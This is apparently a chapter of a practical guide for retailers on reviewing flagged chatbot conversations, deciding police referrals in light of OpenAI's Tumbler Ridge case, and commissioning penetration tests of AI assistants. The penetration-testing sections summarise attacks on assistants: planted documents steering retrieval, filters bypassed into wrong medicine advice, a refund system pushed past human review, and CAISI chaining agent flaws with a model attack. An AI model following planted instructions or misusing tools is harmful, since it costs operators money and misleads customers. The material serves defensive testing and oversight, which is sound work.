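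Another cause is that wrong answers can be well written. *LAAF* (Chaturvedi, Ahmad and colleagues, 2026), a review of 122 studies on who is accountable for the output of language models, points out that the tone of a reply is no reliable guide to whether anything supports it. The wrong answer about the heater was as polite and well written as a correct one. A reviewer who sees only the transcript could spot the error only by already knowing about heaters. Any careful reviewer could find it with the manual and the retrieved customer review beside the transcript.

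The third cause is automation bias, the tendency to accept a machine's verdict even when the available evidence contradicts it. A reviewer who sees "low risk, 0.12" above a conversation starts reading with the opinion that it is harmless. The bias can also work through habit, because after a few hundred false alarms, closing the next one starts to feel safe. Only 8 of the 58 flagged conversations are harmful, so a reviewer who closed every case as harmless without reading it would be right 86% of the time.

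Chaturvedi and colleagues found that the literature often calls for human oversight without stating "which human reviews, on what evidence, and with what authority to overrule". A shop can use those questions to test its own queue. A customer service agent who reads flagged answers without seeing their sources, and whose only button is "confirm", contributes almost nothing. If she can open the sources, record a different verdict and have a product page withdrawn from retrieval, her review can change what the next customer is told.

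The same review found that researchers had argued for most accountability mechanisms without measuring them, and that the governance literature measured neither oversight nor redress. Psychologists have studied automation bias in pilots and doctors, but error rates from those settings are not estimates of how often chat reviewers make mistakes, so an operator has to test its own reviewers to know how accurate they are.

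### Testing the reviewers

The most direct test of reviewers is to put cases with known answers into the queue without marking them as tests. Suppose each reviewer gets one harmful test case per working day, or about 20 a month, and one reviewer catches 16. Her measured recall is 80%, but with so few cases the true figure could be from about 58% to 92%, which is too wide a range to compare her with a colleague who caught 18. If five reviewers together caught 80 of 100 cases, the range would narrow to about 71% to 87%, which is good enough to judge the queue as a whole.

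The operator can also use test cases to measure automation bias, by preparing cases of similar difficulty and showing some without a machine verdict, some with a correct one and some with a wrong one. If reviewers decide 45 of 50 cases correctly without a verdict and 30 of 50 with a wrong one, the wrong verdicts have lowered their accuracy by 30 percentage points. To reduce the bias, the operator could hide the verdict until reviewers have recorded their own. They could still change their decision after seeing it, and the log would keep both decisions.

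The test cases have to be realistic, so old conversations with the personal details removed are better than invented ones. The system should reveal that a case was a test as soon as the reviewer has made her decision, so that she doesn't call anyone about it.

Double review tests agreement instead of accuracy. Two people judge the same case without seeing each other's decision. Suppose they do this for 58 cases. They both mark 4 as harmful and 46 as harmless, and they disagree about the other 8, with each marking 4 of them as harmful. They agree on 50 out of 58, or 86%, which sounds good. But most cases are harmless, so two people who marked 8 cases each at random would also agree on about 76%. Cohen's kappa, a common measure of agreement, corrects for this:

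κ = (*p*ₒ − *p*ₑ) / (1 − *p*ₑ),

where *p*ₒ is the observed agreement and *p*ₑ the agreement expected by chance. Here it is (0.862 − 0.762) / (1 − 0.762), or about 0.42, on a scale where 1 is perfect agreement and 0 is no better than chance. The raw counts make the same point more plainly. Of the 12 conversations that at least one reviewer thought harmful, they agreed on 4.

Low agreement often means that the written criteria are vague. If the rule is "Mark misleading answers as harmful", two sensible reviewers could disagree about a reply that gives the right returns period but omits the exception for opened food. A better rule would define an answer as wrong if a customer who followed it would lose money or a right that the current policy gives them, and would include the opened food case as an example. Reviewers should also note the sentence that decided the case, which takes a few seconds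 and is hard to do without reading the reply.

Double review doesn't replace the test cases, because two reviewers can agree and both be wrong, particularly if the same fluent answer misled them. Reading all 58 flags twice would add 9.7 hours of work a day, while reading 12 of them twice adds 2 hours. Those 12 second readings, plus one test case for each of the three reviewers on duty, bring the day's work from 14.7 hours to 17.2, just within the 18 available. On a busy day, the second readings can wait until the next morning.

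### Language models as first readers

A language model can read a long conversation in seconds, so it could screen the queue first and close the cases it classifies as harmless. If gpt-5.4-mini did this with the same error rates as in Hu's tests, about 11 of the 58 flagged cases would remain for people. This would save reviewers nearly 8 hours a day, but the model would wrongly close between one and two of the 8 harmful conversations. It could miss more, because the cases in the queue have already proved hard for two automatic checks to classify.

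Using the model to order the queue avoids most of that loss, since people still read every case. The model can also translate a conversation, find the passages about self-harm in a very long transcript, or place the shop's policy next to the answer that contradicts it. Summaries are riskier. "Customer asked about heater safety and received a helpful answer" would be a fair summary of the heater conversation, but a reviewer who read only the summary would close the case. Reviewers need a link from each claim to the original words.

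The Brooks case suggests that even a good classifier achieves nothing if its flags don't reach a person who will act on them. Adler found that OpenAI's own safety tools repeatedly flag ChatGPT's messages to Brooks. He told Fortune that the company had classifiers that could detect the problem, but that the signal was "disconnected from the rest of the safety loop".

Reviewers may also use AI tools without permission. IBTimes UK's *OpenAI Contractors Hired To Humanise ChatGPT Were Caught Using AI* (2026) describes a 404 Media investigation which found that contractors reviewing OpenAI-related output had lost their jobs or projects for using AI tools despite explicit bans. They were rating answers, not handling safety cases, but a shop's reviewers could do the same. The shop would still believe that a person had read each conversation, and a customer's messages might have gone to yet another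 company.

A ban on unapproved AI tools is hard to enforce on its own, especially when reviewers work from home. Test cases help only partly, because a good model may pass them. An approved tool inside the review system removes much of the temptation to use others, keeps the conversations inside that system and records which cases the reviewer opened.

### The effect on the reviewers

Chaturvedi and colleagues list exploitative labelling work among the harms of language models, and reading a review queue can be similar work. The invented assistant's reviewers receive 8 harmful conversations a day, or 2,920 a year, which is nearly 600 for each of the five employees. Many will be jailbreaks and other nuisances, but some will be about suicide, violence or abuse, and the reviewers will rarely learn what happened to the people who wrote them.

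A rota can spread the worst cases among reviewers so that they don't always go to the person who handles them best. Reviewers should be able to pass a case to a colleague without giving a reason, take a break after a bad one without falling behind a quota, and talk to a counsellor during working hours. Reading the 100 sampled conversations also helps, because an hour of routine questions about delivery times gives reviewers a rest from the flagged cases and reminds them what ordinary visitors sound like.

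Reviewers who are paid or praised for the number of cases they close will learn to avoid long ones, and the case of the man at the pharmacy is likely to be long. The operator can count closed cases to plan staffing, and judge individual reviewers on their test cases and the quality of their notes. If a reviewer's accuracy falls after several weeks on distressing cases, the operator should probably change that reviewer's rota first.

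## Deciding what to do with a flagged conversation

About 50 of the invented assistant's 58 daily flags are harmless, so the reviewer will dismiss most flagged conversations after reading them. The others may require anything from correcting a product page to calling the police. The operator should list the possible decisions beforehand, because a reviewer alone on a night shift would find it hard to work them out.

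### From dismissal to the police

The list below is for the retailer.

| Decision | Evidence it needs | Who can make it | Harm if it is wrong |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Dismiss | The full conversation and its sources show no problem | Any reviewer, who notes the reason | A real problem continues |
| Correct an answer | The current policy or manual contradicts the assistant | Reviewer withdraws the source; customer service manager approves the new wording | Other visitors get a new wrong answer |
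| Warn or restrict | Repeated misuse from one account or session | Any reviewer, for up to a day | A customer loses the chat for a day |
| Ban | A serious breach, or more misuse after a warning | Vendor's security lead, who gives reasons and offers an appeal | An innocent customer loses the service |
| Notify a third party, such as a parent | Someone may be in danger, and this person can probably help | Trained person named by the retailer | Private information may reach the person causing the danger |
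| Notify the police | A believable risk that someone will be seriously hurt | Any reviewer, who first calls the trained person or deputy unless it is an emergency | Police visit a harmless person |

OpenAI uses some of the milder measures on ChatGPT. The Indian Express' *OpenAI introduces new image classifier, warning screens to tackle CSAM on ChatGPT* (2026) describes a 24-hour suspension as a warning to users who ask for sexualised material about children. Constantin's *ChatGPT teen safety* (2026) reports that ChatGPT will also be able to end a chat when a user seems fixated on violence, and that OpenAI may pause the account if this happens several times.

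A reviewer can ban the user, report the conversation to the police, or do both. A ban depends on whether the user broke the rules, while a police report depends on whether someone is in danger. For example, a visitor who tries forty jailbreaks may deserve a ban without being dangerous, and a frightened customer who has followed the rules may need the police.

A ban also stops the operator from seeing what a user writes next, unless the user returns and the operator recognises them. Reviewers should therefore decide whether anyone is in danger before they close the account.

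### OpenAI's published procedure

OpenAI's *Our commitment to community safety* (2026), published on 28 April, describes how the company handles possible violence on ChatGPT.

Automated systems first search users' messages and behaviour for warning signs. These systems include classifiers, reasoning models, blocklists and tools that compare files' hashes with those of known harmful files.

Trained reviewers then read each flagged conversation in context and consider any pattern in the user's behaviour. They can dismiss the case, give it a low priority, find a breach of the rules or escalate it. If the breach justifies a ban, OpenAI aims to close the account immediately, ban the user's other accounts and stop the user from opening new ones.

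A few cases go on to a deeper investigation, in which staff use structured criteria to assess the overall risk. Mental health and behavioural experts help with difficult cases. OpenAI notifies the police when it finds an "imminent and credible risk of harm to others", even if the user has not mentioned a target, a means or a time. If a teenager's account is linked to a parent's, OpenAI may alert the parent in rare cases of acute distress, but it does not show them the conversation.

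According to OpenAI's *Transparency and content moderation*, banned users can appeal by email or through customer support and supply further information. The company says only that it "may" tell users why they were banned, and a user who doesn't know the reasons will find it hard to argue against them.

Appeals can correct a wrongful ban because the user knows about it and can complain, but they can't undo a police visit. They also don't correct a mistaken decision to close a dangerous user's case, because the possible victim will normally never learn of it.

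OpenAI doesn't publish its structured criteria, its time limits or which role makes the final decision. Another operator can copy the sequence of steps but will have to write its own criteria.

### Tumbler Ridge

On 10 February 2026, an 18-year-old killed eight people in Tumbler Ridge, British Columbia, six of them at the secondary school, and then herself. Bloomberg Law's *OpenAI Flagged Canada Suspect Eight Months Before Mass Shooting* (2026) reported later that month that OpenAI had banned her ChatGPT account in June 2025 without telling the police.

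OpenAI gave its own account on 26 February in a letter to Canada's minister for artificial intelligence. O'Leary (2026), the company's vice president of global policy, writes that an automated system detected the account. Human reviewers then considered whether the user had broken the rules and whether to inform the police. OpenAI banned the user. Based on what it could see at the time, it "did not identify credible and imminent planning" that met its threshold for reporting the user to the police.

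The letter doesn't mention any disagreement among the staff. The Decoder's *OpenAI staff debated alerting Canadian police about violent ChatGPT logs* cites a *Wall Street Journal* report that about a dozen employees discussed the account and that some urged senior managers to contact the police. The managers decided against it.

The shooter also had another ChatGPT account. OpenAI already had a system for recognising banned users who came back, but O'Leary writes that the company discovered this account only after her name became public. According to Mother Jones' *ChatGPT helped "sadistic" school shooter build 3D-printed weapons* (2026), she started using the account soon after the ban and continued until February.

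### Criterion, decision and detection

The case may involve three separate failures, and each would need a different remedy.

The criterion may have been wrong. The attack came eight months after the ban, so if "imminent" means within days or weeks, OpenAI's staff could have applied the rule correctly to someone who later killed eight people. OpenAI has since relaxed its criteria, and O'Leary writes that it would now refer the same account. But its April procedure still requires an imminent risk, and outsiders can't tell what period "imminent" now covers.

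O'Leary says the work with outside experts on the criteria took place "several months" before her letter, so some of the changes probably came before the attack. She doesn't mention anyone using the changed criteria to re-examine old bans. An operator that changes its criteria should recheck recent cases it closed under the old ones.

The decision may have been wrong even under the old criterion. The Straits Times' *OpenAI faces new lawsuits linked to Tumbler Ridge mass shooting* (2026) reports allegations that OpenAI's safety team recommended a referral and company leaders vetoed it. The lawsuits also claim that the decision lay with the company's global affairs chief, Chris Lehane. OpenAI's strategy chief, Jason Kwon, called it "absolutely false" that Lehane was involved. OpenAI has given the conversations to the Canadian police but has not published them, according to Origo's *Kanada pert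 indított az OpenAI ellen a tragikus iskolai lövöldözés után* (2026). Without them, outsiders can't judge whether the June messages met the old criterion.

The failure to detect the returning user is the best documented of the three, because OpenAI admits it. It left the company with no further chance to reconsider its June decision. Monitoring could still have flagged the new conversations by their content, but O'Leary doesn't say whether it did. Even if it did, a reviewer who didn't know about the ban would have treated them as a first offence. Recognising her would have helped only if the reviewers had then done more than ban her again.

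A report in June 2025 might not have prevented the attack. Mother Jones describes a US criminal case against a person accused of advising and paying the shooter during the six months before the attack. The accused has pleaded not guilty. The two allegedly talked every day on Discord, a messaging service, mostly or entirely after OpenAI had banned the account. Police who visited in June could not have found messages sent later, though they might have kept watching the shooter.

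### The dispute over the threshold

OpenAI's staff had already been arguing about referrals in general. In summer 2025, employees met and discussed around ten cases, according to Mint's summary of a *Wall Street Journal* report. The company reportedly referred 15 to 30 cases a year at the time.

The investigators wanted to inform the police far more often. Employees who agreed complained that the company routinely kept quiet about users its own systems had flagged as dangerous. Jay Edelson, a lawyer for Tumbler Ridge plaintiffs, argues that such conversations are very different from a search for where to buy a gun, because the chatbot takes part in the planning.

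The legal team argued for more privacy, a view chief executive Sam Altman had reportedly also expressed. The company worried that too many reports would cause harm themselves, for example when police turn up unannounced and frighten a young person and their family. Large numbers of reports could also overwhelm the police. A YouTube manager made this argument about hate speech to a British public inquiry, according to LBC's *Police would be ‘inundated’ if YouTube reported all hate speech, inquiry hears*. The inquiry's lawyer asked whether he was seriously suggesting that the police would not want the information. The argument is weaker for chat services because nobody proposes that they report every violent remark.

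Two of the cases at the meeting show how hard the choice is. OpenAI had reported a high-school student in Tennessee who seemed to be planning a shooting. It did not report a teenager in Texas who had role-played a shooting at length and uploaded a map of his school and pictures of himself with a gun. As far as employees know, the teenager in Texas has not hurt anyone. That doesn't prove OpenAI was right not to report him, since even a user with a 10% chance of attacking someone would most likely not do so.

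A simple calculation shows what the two sides disagree about. Let *p* be the probability that a user will seriously hurt someone, *B* the harm that a report would then prevent on average, and *C* the harm of reporting a harmless person. Reporting does more good than harm if *pB* is greater than (1 − *p*)*C*, which means that

*p* > *C* / (*B* + *C*).

If reporting someone who would turn violent does 99 times as much good as reporting a harmless person does harm, the operator should report anyone with more than a 1% chance of violence. Close to that threshold, about 99 of every 100 people reported would never have hurt anyone. Someone who accepts this calculation can still favour a higher threshold, either because police visits do more damage than they seem to or because the police can rarely prevent an attack months away. Nobody can measure the chance of violence precisely from a chat, so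 the calculation can't decide an individual case.

### What 200 referrals show

On 30 October 2026, OpenAI announced that it had made over 200 referrals to law enforcement in the third quarter. The earlier figure of 15 to 30 a year, which came from a newspaper's sources, works out to about 4 to 8 a quarter. If both figures count the same thing, referrals have grown at least 25-fold.

Rijo (2026) points out in *OpenAI made over 200 law enforcement referrals in Q3 2026* that OpenAI didn't say how many users or conversations the referrals came from, which agencies received them or how many led to charges. Without this information, readers can't tell whether the increase in referrals reflects a lower threshold, better detection, more users or more dangerous users.

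The count also doesn't show how accurate the referrals were. If a company announces 200 referrals, 150 of them might concern people who really were planning violence, with 50 other such people missed, which would make precision and recall both 75%. Or only 10 of the 200 might be real, with 90 others missed, which would make precision 5% and recall 10%.

Arrests would be an imperfect measure of precision. A talk with a school counsellor may stop an attack without anyone being charged, and an arrest doesn't prove that the suspect was dangerous. One of the two news reports OpenAI linked to as support is about a Brazilian farmer accused of discussing plans to kill his son. His lawyer denies his guilt and says OpenAI gave investigators his messages without ChatGPT's replies. The farmer left custody on 13 August after 54 days, so the police must have arrested him around 20 June, and OpenAI probably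 made that referral before the third quarter began.

OpenAI gives more detail about government requests. Its report for the second half of 2025 lists ten emergency requests for user data and one case in which it disclosed data. The figures don't show whether those decisions were right. The company has promised a safety report every six months from early 2027, but has not committed to publishing the outcomes of its referrals.

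### Lawsuits and inquiries

Altman apologised to the people of Tumbler Ridge in April 2026 (The Next Web, *OpenAI knew. It chose not to call the police*, 2026). Later that month, victims and families filed seven lawsuits in a federal court in California. Students and staff at the school filed thirty more on 2 September. The new plaintiffs want all of OpenAI's internal documents about the decision (Chiang, *OpenAI faces 30 new lawsuits from witnesses to mass shooting*, 2026). Those documents could help show whether managers misapplied the threshold. British Columbia's premier, David Eby, blamed OpenAI for the new suits, saying it had walked away from mediation (The Canadian Press, *Eby blames OpenAI for new Tumbler Ridge lawsuits*, 2026).

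*OpenAI asks U.S. court to dismiss Tumbler Ridge mass shooting lawsuits* (Weichel, 2026) reports that OpenAI had filed dozens of motions to dismiss the cases by 18 September. Three days later, British Columbia and the local school board also sued. The province wants OpenAI to pay for a new school, among other costs. It also wants the company to end some violent chats automatically, undergo independent audits and provide access to the shooter's conversations. OpenAI's 30 October announcement partly covers the demand to end chats automatically.

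*B.C. sues OpenAI* (Sharma, 2026), a cyber security practitioner's reading of the complaint, lists eight legal claims. One, that OpenAI failed to warn the police, relies on *Tarasoff*, a 1976 Californian case about a psychotherapist whose patient killed a woman after talking in therapy about doing so. Another is that OpenAI let a user it had banned for violent misuse back onto ChatGPT. A third is that the company publicly undertook to detect and refer threats, then did so carelessly. That claim is a reason for a small operator not to promise more monitoring than it can provide. As of 22 September, no court had held that an AI company has a duty to warn the police, and none had tested the province's allegations.

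In October, eight US states brought broader cases claiming that ChatGPT had coached users to harm themselves or others. The states want civil penalties, damages and court orders changing how ChatGPT works, according to *OpenAI annonce des restrictions plus strictes sur les informations liées aux armes*.

Novinky.cz's *S plánováním útoků pomáhala AI. Potvrzeno přes 70 mrtvých* (2026) reports that the British inquiry that questioned YouTube also examined Tumbler Ridge in November. The inquiry is investigating the murder of three girls in Southport in 2024 and how to deal with people fixated on violence, so it won't decide whether OpenAI is liable in Canada. OpenAI's Brian Fishman repeated to the inquiry that the company had not found credible and imminent planning. He also said that experts in the legal team make the judgment calls, according to *Southport Inquiry*, a summary by the news aggregator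 Head Topics that misdates the attack to January.

### A rule for a retailer

A retailer has no behavioural experts or investigations team, and may receive only a few threatening messages a year. That makes a written rule more important, since nobody will have had much practice. It could fit on one page:

1. Read the whole conversation and any others from the same account or session.
2. If someone may be seriously hurt within hours, call the emergency number now. You don't need permission.
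3. If you think someone may be in danger but aren't sure, call the named person. If she doesn't answer within ten minutes, call her deputy.
4. In an unsure case, one person is enough to report it, but two must agree before closing it without a report.
5. Don't investigate by contacting the customer or anyone the customer mentions.
6. Write down the decision, the time and the sentence that decided it.

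The fourth point lets a worried reviewer act even if her manager disagrees, which some OpenAI staff reportedly could not do. This will also lead to some needless reports. A retailer with few such cases can probably accept that, but a service with millions of them might not be able to.

The page should name the trained person, her deputy and the vendor's night contact, who can supply the full transcript. The retailer should also find out in advance how to reach the police in the other places it delivers to and add those details to the page, because the local emergency number may connect the reviewer to a control room hundreds of kilometres from the customer.

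A report to the police should include both sides of the conversation, the time, and any name and address the retailer holds. It should also include a warning that someone else may have been using the account. EU data protection law allows a company to share personal data when necessary to protect someone's life, but the retailer should ask a lawyer about the details before a case arises.

### One message

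On a Wednesday, a logged-in customer asks the assistant, "Will the knife set be here by Saturday? My ex is coming over and this time he isn't leaving." The assistant replies that the parcel should arrive on Friday. Monitoring flags the conversation as urgent.

A reviewer who reads the message as a threat would find a target, a means and a time, and would rate it as very serious on a checklist of those three. But the former partner may be moving back in, or the customer may be afraid of him and want the knives to protect herself.

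The reviewer reads the whole conversation. A few minutes before the flagged message, the customer had asked whether a double duvet and "his favourite mugs" would come in the same parcel, which makes a reconciliation much more likely. Saturday is three days away and nothing suggests danger before then, so the reviewer doesn't call the emergency number. She still isn't quite sure, so she calls the named person, who reads the same transcript and agrees that it is harmless. They close the case and record the question about the mugs as the reason. They don't warn or restrict the customer, because she has broken no rule.

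Suppose instead that the customer had written nothing about duvets or mugs, but had mentioned that he hit her the last time he came. The reviewer thinks she is in danger, while the named person thinks the shop should stay out of it. Under the fourth point, the reviewer can report the case alone. The reviewer gives the police the transcript and the delivery address, and asks them whether to hold the parcel. She doesn't telephone the customer, because the man might answer.

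If the customer had written without logging in, the shop could have given the police only the text, the time and an IP address. The shop's best chance to help her would then have been for the assistant to reply with the number of a domestic abuse helpline while she was still in the chat.

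## Commissioning an external penetration test

Reviewers mostly learn about a weakness after a visitor has run into it. External penetration testers can find some weaknesses first.

*Technical Guide to Information Security Testing and Assessment* (Scarfone, Souppaya and colleagues, 2008), a NIST guide for US federal agencies, divides a penetration test into four phases. During planning, the organisation and the testers agree on goals and rules, and management approves them. During discovery, the testers map the system and list possible weaknesses. During the attack phase, they try to exploit each one. Whenever they gain access, they return to discovery, because several small weaknesses can combine into a serious one. Reporting runs alongside the other phases and ends with a final report.

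The same phases suit an assistant, but the testers also have to account for attacks written in ordinary sentences and answers that vary between attempts. The operator makes most of its decisions during planning, starting with what the testers may attack.

### Three scopes

The table compares three scopes for the retailer's assistant.

| | Web application and network | Assistant behaviour | Whole system, with tools and data |
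| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| What the testers attack | Website, widget, chat servers, administration pages | Filters and model, through the chat window | Both of these, plus retrieval, tools, logs and the accounts the assistant uses |
| Example of a finding | A visitor can read another customer's order by contacting the server directly | The assistant promises free shipping for life | A planted review leads the assistant to pay a refund |
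| What the test can miss | Anything a visitor can talk the assistant into | Open servers and stolen passwords | Honest mistakes that no attacker caused |
| Skills the testers need | Web and network security | Language models and the shop's own rules | All of these |
| What the operator must supply | Addresses and test accounts | Test sessions and a list of forbidden answers | Test accounts for every role, test documents, imitation tools |
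| When it may be enough | The assistant has had a separate behaviour test | The assistant only repeats public information, and the site has had a web test | The assistant can read customer data or spend money |

Some weaknesses may go unnoticed under both of the first two scopes. *3 Vulnerabilities in Generative AI Systems and How Penetration Testing Can Help* (Rey, 2025) lists the checks that Rey's firm, Schellman, makes on assistants. One is whether the web page displays replies safely, since program code in a reply might run in the visitor's browser. A web tester may never get the model to write such a reply, and a behaviour tester may look only at its wording.

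For tests with the widest scope, OWASP recommends testing each part separately as well as together. To test retrieval, testers add a document by the same route as ordinary content and check whether the assistant finds it before checking whether the model follows its instructions. They also query the search index directly, using accounts with different permissions. If the index returns another customer's documents, the test fails even if the model does not repeat them.

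If a refund tool's limit exists only as a sentence in the operator's instructions, an attacker who gets the model to ignore those instructions can also exceed the limit. Testers can check whether the tool itself enforces the limit by sending it a request above the limit directly, without involving the model.

OWASP's *AI Testing Guide* has separate chapters on the application, the model, the infrastructure and the data, so a buyer can use it to check a proposal for gaps. Version 1.0 came out in November 2025, according to Srivastava's *OWASP AI Testing Guide (AITG)*.

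*Pentesting for AI and Large Language Models* recommends testing everything that uses the technology, but starting with systems that deal directly with customers if the budget is small. Its author, Manjesh S., works for HackerOne, which sells these tests.

### Rapidflare's annual test

Rapidflare's short public description of its testing shows a buyer who does the work, how often, and what it covers. The security firm Workstreet tests Rapidflare's web application and interfaces once a year and repeats parts of the test after material changes to the web software. The work covers OWASP's list of the ten main web application risks, scans of the code and servers, and attacks on the parts of the network that outsiders can reach.

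A buyer could conclude that someone outside the company regularly looks for ordinary web weaknesses. This outside testing matters more than usual at Rapidflare because the company switched off most of its firewall signatures and relies on defences inside the application. Outside testers are also useful because a team that measures its own controls tends to be confident in results that may not hold up in a real attack.

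But the description mentions neither the safety filter nor prompt injection. A buyer can't conclude from it that anyone outside the company has tried to get past the filter, plant instructions in a retrieved document or make the assistant misuse a tool. The company therefore reports no outside check of the 98.5% block rate from its own benchmark.

The buyer also can't conclude that no such test took place, because the full report may cover more than the public summary. Rapidflare shows the full report to customers who sign a confidentiality agreement and advises them to ask for it early in the buying process. They should look for the date, the version tested, the parts of the system in scope and any findings still open. They should also ask what happens when Rapidflare changes its model or filter instructions, since it mentions retests only after web changes.

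Rapidflare also holds a SOC 2 Type II report, in which an independent auditor reports whether a company's security controls worked over a period of time. An auditor may confirm that the company commissions a penetration test every year without checking whether the test included the filter.

### Four documented findings

Some published cases show what each scope might find or miss. Testing firms choose which successes to publish and rarely write about tests that found nothing, so the cases show what can go wrong but not how often it does.

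Rehme, Piontek and Marx, in *We don't need to hack your AI Agent to hack your AI*, examined a large enterprise's public assistant. Its server was running in debug mode, a developer setting that displays internal details when an error occurs. Those details included an administrator's password, which gave the researchers access to every conversation and uploaded file and let them change how the assistant behaved. They also found working identity tokens, which let software act for a user. One gave access to a staff directory with millions of accounts.

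The failures were in the server's configuration and its handling of passwords and tokens. Nobody attacked the model, so a test of its behaviour could have missed them all. The enterprise had not asked for the review, so this was not a penetration test in the usual sense, but the enterprise fixed the faults after the researchers reported them. *AI Security*, the service page of the researchers' firm, SRLabs, cautions against generalising from this one case.

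Black Lantern Security's *Artificial Foolishness* (2026) describes a client's unfinished chatbot that was reachable from the internet and logged every visitor in as an administrator. The model resisted all the tester's prompt injections, but it still returned a hundred rows of sensitive customer data, because it was built to retrieve data and nobody had restricted which data it could access. The client took the chatbot offline the same day.

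Here the data permissions failed even though the model's safeguards worked, so a test that counted only successful prompt injections would have found no problem. The firm discovered the chatbot during a routine scan for new systems, and a penetration test limited to a list of known addresses would probably have missed it.

Kroll's *Uncovering LLM Vulnerabilities* (2026) reports a test of a retailer's refund service. The service compared a customer's receipt with the purchase records, paid the refund if they matched and sent doubtful cases to a person. Kroll's testers got the AI system to immediately approve a refund that should have gone to manual review. The automated step that decided which cases a person would see had failed, so the reviewers had no chance to reject the refund.

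Kroll also got past an online pharmacy's content filter and made its assistant give inaccurate information about medicines. The firm completed more than 100 assessments involving generative AI in 2025 and says it "frequently" found prompt injection weaknesses, but it doesn't say how often. Its findings also cover only companies that hired it.

The fourth case is a government institute's test of ChatGPT agent, a product that can use websites on a user's behalf. OpenAI's *Working with US CAISI and UK AISI to build more secure AI* (2025) reports that the US Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI) found two security weaknesses in the agent in July 2025. Under certain conditions, these would have let an attacker control the computer systems available to the agent during a session and impersonate the user on websites where the user had logged in.

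CAISI first thought that other protections made the two weaknesses useless to an attacker. It then combined them with an attack on the model, and the combination worked about half the time. Someone testing only the web application might have dismissed the weaknesses as harmless, and someone testing only the model's behaviour might not have found them. OpenAI fixed them within one business day.

Both governments confirm the work took place. NIST (2025), CAISI's parent agency, says it helped identify security issues at OpenAI and Anthropic. The UK AI Security Institute's *How we're working with frontier AI developers to improve model security* describes its collaborations with the same companies. Both publications refer readers to the companies' posts for details, so the success rate and repair time are OpenAI's own figures.

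### Choosing the testers

The test team needs people who understand language models and people who know how to attack computer systems, and OWASP asks for both. A retailer can ask the firm who will do the work and what similar systems they have tested, and request a sample report with the client's details removed. A sample that contains only embarrassing chatbot replies suggests that the firm will not test the systems behind the chat window.

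The tester's independence also matters. Scarfone and colleagues warn against having the same person carry out a formal assessment and fix the problems found. A similar conflict can arise within a testing firm. Kroll, for example, also helps clients adjust their assistants' safeguards, and a client that buys this help should consider having another firm test the result. Workstreet helps companies obtain security certifications, so a buyer could ask Rapidflare whether Workstreet also designed any of the controls it tests.

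External testers see a company's weaknesses and sometimes its customers' data. Scarfone and colleagues recommend checking the testers' skill, experience and integrity, having them sign a confidentiality agreement, and agreeing in advance who pays if the test causes damage.

One firm may not cover everything. SRLabs turns down work that is mainly about content safety or bias. A retailer that also wants to know how its assistant answers a suicidal customer would need another assessor, preferably one with clinical experience.

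### How much the testers should know

A tester who starts with only the public website sees what a stranger would see, which is realistic but slow. A real attacker can take months, while a testing firm might have ten days. If the firm spends four of them working out which tools the assistant can use, a one-page diagram would have given it four more days to attack those tools.

SRLabs tests with three levels of access in turn. Its testers begin as ordinary users, then receive the assistant's instructions and a description of its tools, and finally see the architecture and the code. The firm says each level reveals problems that the others can't. The retailer could give its testers two days as ordinary users and then hand over the instructions and the diagram. The vendor may refuse to share its code.

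In May 2025, the UK's AI Security Institute began working with OpenAI on safeguards against biological misuse. The institute's testers had far more access than a shop's testers can expect. OpenAI gave them unreleased safeguards, models with some protections removed, internal policies and the written reasoning of the automated monitors. It also switched off account bans for them. They produced more than a dozen detailed reports, including some about settings that let harmful material in or out without triggering a moderation check.

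OpenAI points out that some of these failures would have been much harder for real attackers to discover. The report should therefore state what access each finding required. A weakness that a visitor can exploit in an afternoon is more urgent than one that requires the source code, though the second still matters because a former employee may have seen the code.

Testers should also attack the assistant both with and without its filters. The main test should use the live filters, because OWASP recommends including the protections in normal use. A second test with the filters off would show what happens if they go down and the assistant keeps answering without them.

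### Getting permission

The retailer can't authorise an attack on computers that belong to someone else. Scarfone and colleagues say that if a third party hosts some of the systems, it usually has to consent in writing. The same goes for systems that several organisations share. The retailer's assistant involves at least three other companies:

- The vendor runs the chat servers and may keep several shops' data on them. It has to agree to the test and say which parts are off limits.
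- The cloud host rents computers to the vendor. It may already have published rules on which tests its customers can run, and these may forbid flooding a server with traffic.
- The model developer will receive the attack messages and could mistake them for abuse. If it suspends the vendor's account, every shop on that account may lose its assistant. The vendor should ask the developer first and use a separate account for the test.

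A payment company or parcel service connected to the assistant must also consent if the testers will send it requests. Without that consent, the testers can use an imitation of its service.

The permissions belong in a written plan that all these companies accept. Scarfone and colleagues want the plan to set out what the test covers, who may carry it out, how the work is organised, how the testers handle sensitive data and what happens if something goes wrong. It should also list the systems that the testers must not touch, the addresses they will attack from and the telephone numbers of people who can stop the test.

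If the vendor refuses, the retailer can still test its own website and ask to see the vendor's latest report.

### Protecting live customers

If a test might expose real people's information, Scarfone and colleagues advise organisations to consider running it on a copy of the system with invented personal data, but they warn that copies usually differ from the live system in ways that hide weaknesses. OWASP says the test should use the same model version, instructions, tools, permissions and settings as the live service.

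The retailer can run most of the test on a copy and then run a few harmless checks on the live site to confirm that the two behave alike. The copy's refund tool can call a mock payment service, which records what it would have paid. A spending limit for the test also protects the retailer from a large bill for model use.

If a tester plants a false review in the live shop, a real customer may receive an answer based on it. Testers should keep planted documents in the test copy of the shop, or let only their own sessions retrieve them. OWASP also recommends checking that deleting a document removes it from the search index and from stored results.

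The plan should limit how much real data a tester may collect as proof. Rehme and colleagues confirmed their access to the staff directory with a sample request. The Black Lantern Security case involved a hundred customer records, when one or two would have proved the point and exposed fewer people.

Staff also have to be able to tell the test from real events. Otherwise, a reviewer might report an invented threat to the police. The testers should log the time and content of every message. The operator may keep the test secret from most of the monitoring team to see whether they notice it, but someone on duty should be able to identify the testers' sessions. Scarfone and colleagues recommend that testers who discover a real intruder stop work on the affected systems while the organisation responds.

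### Why testers must repeat an attack

An attack that works once on a web server will usually work again, but a language model may refuse a request nineteen times and comply the twentieth time. OWASP therefore recommends running each test several times and reporting how often the attack worked instead of a pass or fail.

The formula for random samples of conversations also applies here, provided that the attempts are independent. If an attack works on average once in 50 tries, testers who try it 20 times have about a 67% chance (0.98^20) of never seeing it work. They need 149 tries for a 95% chance of seeing it work at least once.

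| How often the attack works | Chance that 20 tries miss it | Tries needed for a 95% chance of seeing it |
| --- | --- | --- |
| 1 in 2 | about 1 in a million | 5 |
| 1 in 10 | 12% | 29 |
| 1 in 50 | 67% | 149 |
| 1 in 1,000 | 98% | 2,995 |

An attack that works once in 50 tries is still dangerous on a public website. The hypothetical assistant receives 200 harmful attempts a day, and if all of them used this attack, about four would succeed. An attacker can also use a script to repeat the attack until it works.

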